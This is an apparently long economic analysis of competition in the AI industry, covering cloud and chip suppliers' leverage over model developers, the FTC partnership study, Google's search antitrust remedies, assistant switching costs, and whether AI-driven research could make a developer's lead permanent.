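ASML reported a gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, of 51 percent for 2024, and TSMC reported 56 percent. Nvidia reported 75 percent for the year to January 2025, so it charged about four times what its products cost to make. If production cost is close to marginal cost, Nvidia's Lerner index was about 0.75. As with Kodak, the index leaves out large research costs.

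Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a software platform that works only with Nvidia's products. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, explains that a developer that changes chips has to rewrite any software that works directly with the old ones. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, but at the time of the report they offered them only through their own clouds, so a developer that relied on those chips could not leave the cloud without changing chips too.

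Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, had revenue of $33.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026, and Google Cloud had $30.7 billion, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Amazon is the other large provider. Few newcomers could match their spending. *Off the Rails* (2026), from the investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily, puts the planned capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, at more than $760 billion.

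Data centres also need electricity, which often comes from a utility with no local rival. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) discusses the proposed $420 billion merger of NextEra and Dominion Energy, which the companies promote with forecasts of demand from very large customers such as data centres. Its main concern about electricity is that households could end up paying for unused capacity if the companies build for demand that never arrives.

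### How a supplier can take the developers' profits

Suppose customers buy 12 − P million units of AI output a day at a price of P dollars, and the compute for each unit costs its supplier $2. One company sells all the compute, at w dollars per unit. If many equally good developers compete and have no other costs, they undercut each other until P equals w. The supplier then earns, in millions of dollars a day:

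profit = (w − 2) × (12 − w)

This is highest when w is $7. The table compares that result with two other markets:

| | Customers pay | Supplier side earns | Developer side earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many suppliers, many developers | $2 | $0 | $0 |
| One supplier, many developers | $7 | $25 million | $0 |
| One supplier, one developer | $9.50 | $12.5 million | $6.25 million |

The supplier earns twice as much when developers compete as when it faces a single developer, because a single developer adds its own markup and sells less. A powerful supplier therefore has good reason to want many developers to compete. Frequent releases and price cuts by developers don't show that the industry as a whole is competitive.

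In practice, suppliers have not taken all of developers' profits. Developers in the example make no profit, but Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. Its models differ from its rivals', and it can buy compute from several companies.

Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) argues that power is moving to the cloud companies because computing is getting more expensive while token prices fall. Cloud companies can also profit whichever model a customer chooses. In a September survey of 200 companies, open-weight models accounted for more than a third of business use, up from 23 percent a year earlier. That shift hurts OpenAI and Anthropic, but cloud companies can still rent out the chips that run open-weight models.

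Cloud companies also collect a fee for reselling models. Anthropic made 47 percent of its 2025 sales through Amazon and Google, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Reuters calculated that the two companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar.

### Refusing a customer or favouring one

A supplier can also harm competition by refusing to serve a developer, or by giving it slower service or worse terms than a rival gets. American law generally allows a company that won its monopoly lawfully to charge high prices, but it can forbid exclusion that protects or extends the monopoly. A company that only sells compute has little reason to exclude a developer, since it would lose a customer, but owning part of one developer can give it a reason to exclude that developer's rivals.

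Suppose a cloud company earns $100 million a year from serving developer B, and cutting B off would raise developer A's profit by $300 million. If the cloud company owned all of A, it would gain $200 million by refusing to serve B. If it owned 14.7 percent of A, which is Amazon's stake in Anthropic, it would collect only $44 million of A's extra profit and would lose $56 million overall. Refusal pays only if the stake is above one third and B cannot get its compute elsewhere. By this reasoning, Google has a stronger reason to disadvantage Anthropic to help its own Gemini models than to disadvantage other developers to help Anthropic.

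During a shortage, if a cloud company refuses to supply one customer and another will pay the same price for the chips, it doesn't lose the $100 million, and even a small stake makes favouritism profitable. FTC staff found that in late 2023 some developers waited months to rent AI chips, and that one cloud company wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups.

Model developers could treat their own customers the same way. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell start-ups access to their models while offering products that compete with those start-ups. Ramzanali and Wheeler want a ban on unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality.

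### The FTC's study of three partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to hand over information about three partnerships. By the time it published its study a year later, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The public version leaves out many details, often including which company a finding concerns, but still gives an unusually close view of the contracts.

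The cloud companies received equity or a right to profits, and some rights to a share of revenue. Some also gained influence. At least one could consult its partner's leaders, and Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024. Microsoft was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Another provision effectively prevented a developer from releasing a model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud.

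The investors' rights to information may matter most, because all three build models that compete with their partners' models. At least one cloud company could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. One planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and another described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive.

The FTC staff named three possible harms:

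- Other developers could find it harder to get compute and skilled engineers.
- The partners could find it harder to change cloud provider. OpenAI agreed to move to Azure in July 2019 and was apparently still moving some of its code 17 months later.
- The cloud companies could use confidential information to compete with the developers they had invested in.

The staff presented these as areas to watch. They did not measure the effect on competition or judge whether anyone had broken the law. The companies' documents ended in September 2024. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, partly dissented in a statement that Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined (cited in Troutman, 2025).

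### Amazon's money goes around

Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic in 2023, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). A September 2023 contract reportedly required Anthropic to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. As Anthropic pays for computing, the money returns to Amazon as cloud revenue. Amazon also keeps the notes it bought with its investment, which it could exchange for Anthropic shares.

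If Amazon spent 60 percent of the price on supplying the computing, the whole arrangement would cost it $2.4 billion rather than $4 billion. The risk was also smaller than it looked. One cloud company in the FTC study noted that it could rent the equipment to others or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

The notes rose sharply in value. Amazon could exchange them for Anthropic shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year of the investment, and Anthropic offered its shares to the public in November 2026 at $70 to $78. At $2.09, $4 billion buys 1.9 billion shares, which would be worth $134 billion at $70 each. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, mostly by revaluing its holding after a funding round. Sharma argues that such paper gains and the returning cloud revenue together inflate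 an AI bubble.

Amazon's investment can cover only part of Anthropic's current spending commitment, though. Amazon has now invested $13 billion and promised up to $20 billion more. Anthropic has promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud within ten years, according to Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic*. Even if Amazon invests the full amount, that would cover at most a third of the sum, and the rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. The 2026 commitments are therefore only partly circular, while the 2023 deal fits that description well.

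Microsoft now receives far more from OpenAI in a year than it had invested by 2024. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 percent of its total revenue. Part of this is a share of OpenAI's revenue, and Microsoft has to pay to run the computers OpenAI uses. If OpenAI's customers or investors stopped paying, Microsoft would lose revenue and the value of its stake at the same time.

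### Who owns what now

Infobae reports Microsoft's stake from an account of the company's quarterly filing. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports the Anthropic figures from an amended filing for the company's share sale.

| Investor and developer | Stake | Change or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | 24% (September 2026) | About 27% in October 2025 |
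| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.7% (after the share sale) | 23.8% if it exchanged all its notes |
| Google in Anthropic | 13.7% (after the share sale) | Includes about $10 billion of shares bought alongside the sale |

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and Anthropic's founders keep control through a separate class of shares. Companies further up the supply chain are also becoming shareholders. Clubic lists seven companies that agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering. They include Nvidia, the memory maker Micron and an affiliate of TSMC.

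### Rivals that the largest companies paid for

Without these investments, there might be fewer frontier developers today. Amazon and Google supplied much of the money that Anthropic needed to survive its early losses. Google helped finance a competitor with a larger share of business spending on models than Google itself. The developers also gained discounts, technical help and access to the cloud companies' customers. Anthropic described this access as an advantage in its prospectus, but also warned that conflicts of interest could affect its supply of compute.

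Some of the restrictions have loosened since the FTC study. Microsoft's exclusive position began to weaken in October 2025, and under an April 2026 agreement OpenAI can use other clouds. But OpenAI is still committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, as it promised in October 2025, and must share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a limit.

Sharma treats emails released in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI as evidence that Microsoft invested in OpenAI to protect its cloud business from competition. The emails show that Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, doubted that OpenAI was close to a major breakthrough but feared it would "ditch Azure for AWS", Amazon's cloud. But Scott's fear also shows that OpenAI could threaten to leave, which gave it bargaining power and probably helped it obtain the money.

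AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, defends acquisitions on the related ground that start-ups innovate more when they hope a large platform will buy them. That hope may lead to more start-ups, but not to independent rivals if the successful ones are sold.

The case for cloud companies' investments was much stronger in 2023, when Anthropic was small and had few other ways to raise billions of dollars. By November 2026 it could raise tens of billions by selling shares to the public. The long spending commitments will remain even though the developers can now choose from more investors.

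### What a crash would do

Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust in AI like those in the railway industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. American railway companies borrowed heavily to build lines ahead of demand, and many went bankrupt after the Panic of 1873. After another panic in 1893, bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined failed lines into a few large systems.

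AI companies have also borrowed to build. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility*, published in July 2026, put their new debt for the year at $570 billion. Fat Tail Daily reported that by late November, chip shares were about 40 percent below their June peak and Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offering price. This was still not the kind of bust Wheeler describes, because Anthropic completed its very large share sale during the fall.

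Wheeler's prediction is most convincing for smaller cloud companies. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI developers, was paying 16 percent interest on long-term debt in October, according to Common Dreams' *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?*. Microsoft made a net profit of $36.6 billion in one quarter. If companies like CoreWeave failed, Microsoft and the other large providers could buy their data centres cheaply, and developers would have fewer companies to rent chips from.

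Start-ups are also likely targets. In January Mint's *Meta’s Manus purchase fits a pattern of global AI industry consolidation* (2026) predicted that start-ups would be sold cheaply if confidence in AI fell. But large companies were already absorbing them during the boom. Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion to license technology from the chip start-up Groq and hired some of its executives. Google paid $2.4 billion for the assets and staff of Windsurf, which made AI coding software.

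Absorbing Anthropic or OpenAI would be much harder. The top of Anthropic's price range valued it at about $1.4 trillion, so it would still be worth $280 billion after losing 80 percent of its value. A buyer would need the founders' consent, and competition authorities would scrutinize the deal. But if Anthropic could not pay the companies that supply its compute, they could demand more control or better terms without buying it. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic has signed $657 billion of infrastructure deals and cannot cancel $498 billion of them, though estimates of its commitments vary.

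A crash would hurt the largest companies too. If Anthropic became worthless, Amazon would lose shares worth roughly 5 percent of its market value, as well as a major cloud customer. Amazon could probably survive that, which supports Wheeler's view that a crash would hurt weaker companies more.

A crash could also make entry cheaper by lowering the price of chips and data centres. Asad Ramzanali, Wheeler's co-author on the discrimination proposal, argues that a crash could open the way to reform if lawmakers prepare for it (interview in Hendrix, 2026, *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*).

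### Investigations and takeovers

Ferguson said in August that he didn't want companies to buy their way to a monopoly "somewhere in the supply chain", Broadband Breakfast reported. Bologa (2026) writes in *AI Antitrust* that the FTC is reportedly investigating whether Arm, which licenses essential processor designs, is using its control of them while it competes in data-centre chips. Sharma mentions reported FTC scrutiny of Microsoft's AI and cloud businesses. Mint reported in January that US authorities were also investigating some deals in which large companies license a start-up's technology and hire its staff.

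The US Justice Department is asking questions about Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models. Nvidia could make the site work best with its own chips and CUDA software, so that users of those models would find it harder to choose other hardware. Nvidia says the site will continue to support a range of chip and cloud companies.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, bought the coding tool Cursor and had renamed it Grok Build by early December. Programmers used Cursor with models from several developers, so SpaceX now controls a product through which xAI's rivals reached customers.

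European regulators are also examining the Hugging Face deal, although the company falls below the usual threshold for a merger review. At least two of the companies in a merger normally need more than €250 million each in annual EU sales, and Hugging Face's revenue is $150 million worldwide. Nvidia has challenged the EU's review of its earlier purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up that also fell below the threshold, and the European Court of Justice is due to rule in December 2026. A victory for Nvidia could make it harder for the EU to stop a large supplier from buying young companies before they earn much revenue.

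## Search engines and chat assistants

Google has led web search for well over a decade, and in 2024 an American court ruled that it had kept that position partly by illegal means. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini now answer many of the questions people used to type into a search box. They could end Google's dominance or create another market whose leader is just as hard to displace.

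### How a chance lead can become permanent

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur explained how a small early lead can decide a market. In his model, two technologies, A and B, both improve as more people adopt them. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each buys whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment. An earlier version of the model appears in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

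Suppose buyers value the technology they naturally prefer at $10 and the other at $7.50, and each earlier sale of a technology adds $1 to its value. One possible run is:

| Buyer | Naturally prefers | A is worth | B is worth | Buys | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $10.00 | $7.50 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | $8.50 | $10.00 | B | 0 |
| 3 | A | $11.00 | $8.50 | A | 1 |
| 4 | A | $12.00 | $8.50 | A | 2 |
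| 5 | A | $13.00 | $8.50 | A | 3 |
| 6 | B | $11.50 | $11.00 | A | 4 |

The sixth buyer prefers B but buys A, because A's lead of three customers is worth $3 and the preference only $2.50. Every later buyer also chooses A. If buyers 3, 4 and 5 had happened to prefer B, B would have won in the same way. With these numbers, the market locks in after an average of nine buyers.

Someone who knew every buyer's tastes could calculate the odds but not the winner. If A needs a lead of a customers to win over the people who prefer B, and B needs a lead of b customers to win over the people who prefer A, then:

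chance that A wins = b / (a + b)

Each technology needs a lead of 3 here, so each has an even chance of winning. If B needed a lead of 6, A would win two-thirds of the time.

The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose all buyers are alike, and technology A is worth $10 to them at first and $1 more after each sale, while technology B is worth $8 at first and $2 more after each sale. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after. The 101st buyer gets something worth $110, but B would have been worth $208 if the first 100 buyers had chosen it.

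A subsidy can undo lock-in if it comes early or is very large. After the sixth sale in the table, a discount of just over $1.50 on B would win back a buyer who prefers it. After another 100 sales of A, the discount would have to exceed $101.50. Lock-in also fails if the technologies stop improving. If only the first two sales of each technology improved it, A's advantage could never exceed $2, and people who prefer B would keep buying it.

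The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* gives Google's victory over Yahoo and AltaVista as an example of this process. But in Arthur's model, buyers choose once and own only one technology, and no company controls either technology or pays to promote it. In practice, people can use two search engines or assistants in the same afternoon, and companies pay heavily for theirs to be the one people see first.

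### Defaults and data in the Google case

Google pays Apple, Samsung, Mozilla and others tens of billions of dollars a year to be their default search engine, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect*. A phone or browser uses its default search engine unless the user changes the setting. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that Google had used exclusive default contracts to maintain an illegal monopoly. About half of all US searches went through defaults under these contracts, including 28 percent on Apple's devices.

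Defaults strongly influence which search engine people use. Google estimated in 2020 that it would lose 60 to 80 percent of its searches on iPhones if Apple chose another default. In one of Google's studies, more than half of the US iPhone users were unsure which search engine their browser used. Bing, the default on Microsoft's Edge browser, handled about 80 percent of searches there.

Yet Google had about 80 percent of all searches on Windows computers, where Edge and Bing are the defaults. Most of these searches came through its Chrome browser, but Chrome's popularity can't fully explain Google's share, which was just as high when Chrome launched. Mehta reasoned that defaults have less influence when people know of a product they think is better. Defaults are also easier to change on a computer than on a phone.

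The other main finding concerned data feedback, in which a search engine uses people's clicks to adjust its results. If people who search for a phrase keep clicking the third result, the search engine moves that result up. Google received nine times as many searches as all its US rivals combined, and 13 months of its user data equalled more than 17 years of Bing's. Google's lead in data is greatest for unusual searches. In a sample of 3.7 million different phrases, 93 percent had been searched only on Google and 4.8 percent only on Bing.

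This advantage has limits, as Google's older ranking systems were trained on up to a trillion examples, while newer ones need about a billion. Mehta accepted that each additional piece of data helps less than the last, but found no clear point at which more data stops being useful.

Being the default brings a search engine more searches, which improve its results and earn advertising revenue that pays for more defaults. A start-up called Neeva built its own search engine but could not become a default on any major browser, and its founders gave up on consumer search. The lock-in Arthur described can happen without misconduct, but in search the leader was also paying to keep rivals from gaining customers.

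### What the court ordered and what it refused

Mehta announced the remedies in September 2025 in *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). Google may not sign exclusive contracts for its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or Gemini. It must give qualified competitors some of its data on web pages and on how people use search results. It must also sell them search results and search advertisements (syndication) while they develop their own technology. The judgment lasts six years.

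The court refused to make Google sell Chrome, and rejected a plan that could later have forced a sale of Android, its phone operating system. It also declined to make Google offer people a choice of search engines on its products, or to forbid Google from favouring its own services. Most importantly, Google can still pay to be the default. Mehta thought a ban on payments would seriously harm the companies that receive them, including browser makers.

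No witness at the original trial had described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but by the hearings on remedies it was a main subject. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Google's US searches had risen by 1.5 to 2 percent since it began showing AI-written answers above its results. Mehta concluded that assistants might eventually challenge Google, and that Google should not be free to use the same tactics against them.

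Google then asked for looser rules for Gemini, such as permission to license Google Maps only to phone makers that also carried Gemini. The court refused in a second *Memorandum Opinion* in December 2025 and ruled that default contracts must end after one year. The court also said that OpenAI, once it becomes a qualified competitor, should easily keep that status.

In Arthur's model, sharing data addresses the source of lock-in. If each sale of A improved B just as much, a lead would give A no advantage. Some historical evidence supports this approach. *Designing Europe’s Search Data Sharing Rules for Competition in the AI Era* (Cooper and Arnao, 2026) cites research on a 1956 settlement that made AT&T license its patents for free. Innovation building on those patents rose by 12 percent compared with innovation building on similar patents that the settlement did not cover.

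### Appeals and delays

Both sides have appealed. Google argues that Apple chose it on merit and that no evidence shows its partners would have picked a rival without the contracts, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). It also wants AI companies excluded from the data sharing because they are already growing very fast without it. Verdict's *US government appeals remedy in Google search antitrust case* reports that the Justice Department and most of the states in the case filed their own appeal in February 2026.

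The states want the appeals court to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine. Without a ban, they say, Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The court has scheduled arguments for January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

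The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but in May Google still did not have to share any data, because nobody had settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies qualified. *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026) reports that on 30 October Mehta expressed concern about continuing delays in the preparations. Google has accused the government of demanding more than the court ordered. So the case provides strong evidence about how a leader stays ahead, but almost none yet about whether data sharing can help rivals catch up.

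### How many people use each assistant

In *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in September 2026. ChatGPT had just over 800 million in October 2025. PPC Land reported that Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier. Both totals grew by about half, so Gemini has not obviously grown at ChatGPT's expense. Gemini's monthly total includes people who open the app only once a month, so the gap between the two is wider than it looks.

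Older figures show a much larger gap. The court's September opinion cites OpenAI's estimate that in December 2024 it had about 85 percent of the US market, with Gemini at 7 percent and Anthropic's Claude at 3 percent. Those shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of over 7,200, compared with 2,770 for business spending on models in 2025. In March 2025 Google estimated that people sent ChatGPT 1.2 billion queries a day and Gemini 140 million.

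Gemini was late and initially unpopular but has gained a billion users, which suggests that the market is open to challengers. Its success is much weaker evidence that a start-up could do the same, because Google owns Android, Chrome and the leading search engine, and could put Gemini in front of people who already used them.

### Other users and outside developers

Direct network effects are still weak for assistants, as Korinek and Vipra argued. DeepSeek's chatbot gained tens of millions of users within about a month of its launch, which would be very hard for a new social network. OpenAI added group chats to ChatGPT in November 2025, which gives friends some reason to choose the same assistant, but most conversations with an assistant still involve only one person.

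Indirect network effects could matter more, because outside companies want to connect their services to popular assistants. In a small example from the search case, an online travel company refused to share its information with Bing because too few people used the search engine. But Bing had agreements with Booking.com, Expedia and many others, so its small size did not shut it out.

Assistants have a common method of connecting to outside tools, an advantage that phones and computers lacked. Anthropic published this method, the Model Context Protocol, in 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025. A restaurant-booking company that builds a connection for ChatGPT can therefore reuse most of the work for Claude or Gemini. This would help less if the companies behind the largest assistants started demanding exclusive deals or gave their own services better placement.

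### Learning from users

User data matters less to a chat assistant than to a search engine, because language models improve mainly by other means. Google built several of its earlier language models without any data from its search users. Developers learn from conversations what people ask for and which answers they reject, but a small rival can pay people to test its model. It would be much harder to pay people to reproduce years of searches and clicks.

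Assistants need current facts and often get them by running a web search and reading the results, which developers call grounding. OpenAI asked Google for a grounding partnership, but Google declined. OpenAI was unhappy with the quality of other search providers, so it started building its own index of the web. Google's Gemini app can use parts of Google's search technology that outside customers cannot. Google's advantage in search data can therefore carry over to assistants, even if conversations themselves add little.

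The American remedies may leave much of this advantage in place. *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the technical committee that helps carry out the judgment told Mehta that AI companies could receive Google's results while Google blocked their use for grounding. An AI company could then show people a list of Google results but could not have its model read them to write an answer, which is probably the more valuable use.

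Syndication is also temporary and partial. Sumit Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, explains that a competitor may use it for at most 40 percent of its searches in the first year, and for fewer later. Sharma still considers syndication and data sharing the most promising remedies, if prices are low and the data is recent.

### Memory and the cost of switching

Assistants increasingly remember a user's job, family, writing style and past projects. If teaching a new assistant all this takes three hours, and the new assistant saves five minutes a week, the user needs 36 weeks to recover the time spent switching. A better model will probably have appeared elsewhere by then, so many people would reasonably stay with the assistant they have.

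But this information is unusually easy to move. The old assistant can write a summary in ordinary language, and the new one can read it. If that takes ten minutes instead of three hours, the user makes up the lost time in two weeks. Anthropic has offered a tool for importing memories from other assistants this way. A summary loses detail, though, and people who have organised years of work inside one product have more to move than a list of preferences.

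The available figures suggest that people rarely use several assistants. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in late 2025 that fewer than 10 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users also visited another leading assistant. Habit or satisfaction would produce the same figure, so it doesn't show that the assistant's memory keeps users from leaving. Because people can try free alternatives, the low figure may also partly reflect a lack of interest in them.

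Companies are slow to switch too. Menlo Ventures found in mid-2025 that 11 percent of the companies it surveyed had changed their model supplier in the previous year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Yet Anthropic was able to overtake OpenAI in business spending around that time because the market was growing so fast that new spending mattered more than old customers. Many new buyers chose a challenger, whereas in Arthur's model they all eventually follow the leader.

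### Defaults on phones and in office software

ChatGPT became the most popular assistant without being the default on any major phone, which suggests that defaults are not essential. They are not sufficient either. Microsoft built Copilot into Windows, Office and Edge, but OpenAI estimated in December 2024 that Copilot and the search start-up Perplexity together had only about 5 percent of the US market. As with Google on Windows, people went out of their way to get a product they preferred.

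Defaults may matter more once assistants are about equally good. In the search case, defaults had the strongest effect on satisfied people who saw no reason to change. Gemini gained most of its users after its models had become competitive with OpenAI's, so it is hard to separate the effect of better models from that of Google's reach.

Google's rivals can get onto phones, but often in a less prominent place. Apple began integrating ChatGPT into its devices in December 2024. Motorola agreed to preload Perplexity's app, but not on the home screen, and owners cannot start it by voice. Google has agreements with Samsung, Motorola and Lenovo to promote Gemini.

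Soon after the final judgment, Apple signed a multi-year deal worth billions of dollars to build Google's Gemini into Siri, its voice assistant. Sharma sees this as a sign that limits on default contracts will do little, because Google can still outbid everyone else. The one-year limit applies to contracts for distributing Google's own products, so it probably does not cover a deal that puts Google's model inside Apple's assistant. But Apple had first partnered with OpenAI, the market leader, and that did not keep Google out.

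### Agents with access to a user's accounts

Assistants that act for their users could be much harder to switch away from than those that only answer questions. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December. Fortune reported that they can send emails and buy things through the accounts a user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its competing agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA.

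Someone who changes agents has to reconnect each account and repeat any standing instructions, such as which bills to pay automatically. They also have to decide whether to trust the new agent with their money. An agent that has handled a person's shopping for a year without a serious mistake has an advantage that a new agent can't get from a summary of the person's preferences.

However, a capable agent could do most of the moving itself. It could export files, list the connected accounts and guide its replacement through the setup, if its developer allows this. Dots has existed for only about three months, so nobody yet knows how often people will switch.

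The companies that own the accounts may have more power than those that build the agents. Google controls Gmail and Android, and Meta controls WhatsApp and Instagram. Either could give its own agent better access than a competitor's. The American judgment does not forbid Google from favouring its own services.

### European rules on access for rivals

The European Union has gone further than the American court. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features to competing assistants, according to The News International's *Google ordered to open search data to AI rivals under EU rules* (2026). For example, people could start a rival assistant by voice and have it book a taxi. The order would remove one of the disadvantages Perplexity accepted on Motorola's phones.

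The Commission also ordered Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines and with chatbots that search the web, as Southern (2026) explains in *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*. The data includes what people search for, how the results are ranked and which ones people click. Writing about the draft rules in June, Cooper and Arnao said the American remedy covered a much narrower range of data.

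Messaging apps raise the same issue. In October 2025 Meta announced terms that would bar general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business service, while its own assistant remained available. The European Commission opened an investigation that December, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms there. In February 2026 the Commission said it intended to make Meta restore access while the investigation continued. In March Meta offered to readmit rivals in Europe for a year if they paid a fee.

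Google challenged the Commission's orders in court in late September and asked the court to suspend them, The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports. Google says sharing search data could expose private information about millions of Europeans, while the Commission says anonymisation will protect them. Unless the court intervenes, Google must start sharing the data by January 2027 and people should see the Android changes by July 2027, according to Cybernews' *Google challenges EU search data order for AI rivals*.

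## Whether AI that does AI research makes a lead permanent

Habits, defaults and stored data help a leader keep its customers, but a rival can still win them over with a much better product. The strongest version of the lock-in argument is that rivals will eventually be unable to build one. Once AI systems do most of the research that produces better AI systems, which is called recursive self-improvement, the developer with the best model will also have the best researchers. It could then improve its models faster than any rival.

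### Two developers six months apart

Suppose a developer's rate of progress depends only on how capable its models already are:

rate of progress = r × A^p

A is capability, measured by how much research the models can do, and r is a constant. The exponent p sets how strongly current capability speeds up further progress. The follower starts at 1, where the leader was six months ago, and the leader starts at 2.

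If p is 1, growth is proportional and capability doubles every six months. If p is about 1.32, growth is faster than proportional, and each doubling takes 80 percent as long as the one before:

| Months from now | Proportional growth: leader, follower | Faster growth: leader, follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| 6 | 4, 2 | 4.9, 2 |
| 12 | 8, 4 | 17, 4.9 |
| 18 | 16, 8 | 148, 17 |

With proportional growth, the gap widens from 1 to 8, but the leader stays exactly twice as capable as the follower. With faster-than-proportional growth, the leader goes from twice as capable to almost nine times as capable. The formula for this second case gives the leader infinite capability after 24 months, which is impossible. Growth would have to slow before then, but the leader could already be very far ahead.

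In both cases the follower stays six months behind, because it moves along the same path but started later. But with faster growth, far more happens in those six months, so the number of months is a poor measure of how much a lead matters.

The follower can also learn from the leader, although copying alone never puts it ahead. Suppose copying removes a quarter of the remaining delay every six months, so that the delay falls from 6 months to 4.5, then 3.4, then 2.5. After 18 months of proportional growth, the leader is only 1.3 times as capable as the follower. But with faster growth, it is three times as capable, up from twice, even though the delay has shrunk by more than half.

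The delay itself grows if the leader's success slows the follower. Suppose growth is proportional, but the leader uses its higher revenue to outbid the follower for chips, and the follower progresses at 80 percent of the leader's pace as a result. In two years the leader doubles its capability four times and the follower 3.2 times. The follower would then need another 13.5 months to reach the level the leader had at the end of those two years.

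### Better researchers and harder problems

Growth is faster than proportional only if AI's help with research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If a doubling of capability doubles research labour while compute stays the same, the formula Tadepalli used implies that research becomes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. If the next doubling also requires 17 percent more research than the last one, it takes 80 percent as long, as in the table.

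But if the next doubling requires 60 percent more research, it will take longer than the last one, even though AI is doing more of the work. As progress slows, the leader's advantage in capability shrinks, even if the leader stays six months ahead. So recursive self-improvement doesn't guarantee a runaway lead, and whether it produces one depends on numbers that only the developers can measure well.

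### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and on 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

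METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, staff surveys, and data crediting particular employees with particular advances, thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's researchers held about 15 interviews, which excluded the most sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information METR had asked for.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

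Anthropic had earlier put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that the public couldn't use, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Anyone who compared only public products would have underestimated how fast Anthropic was moving.

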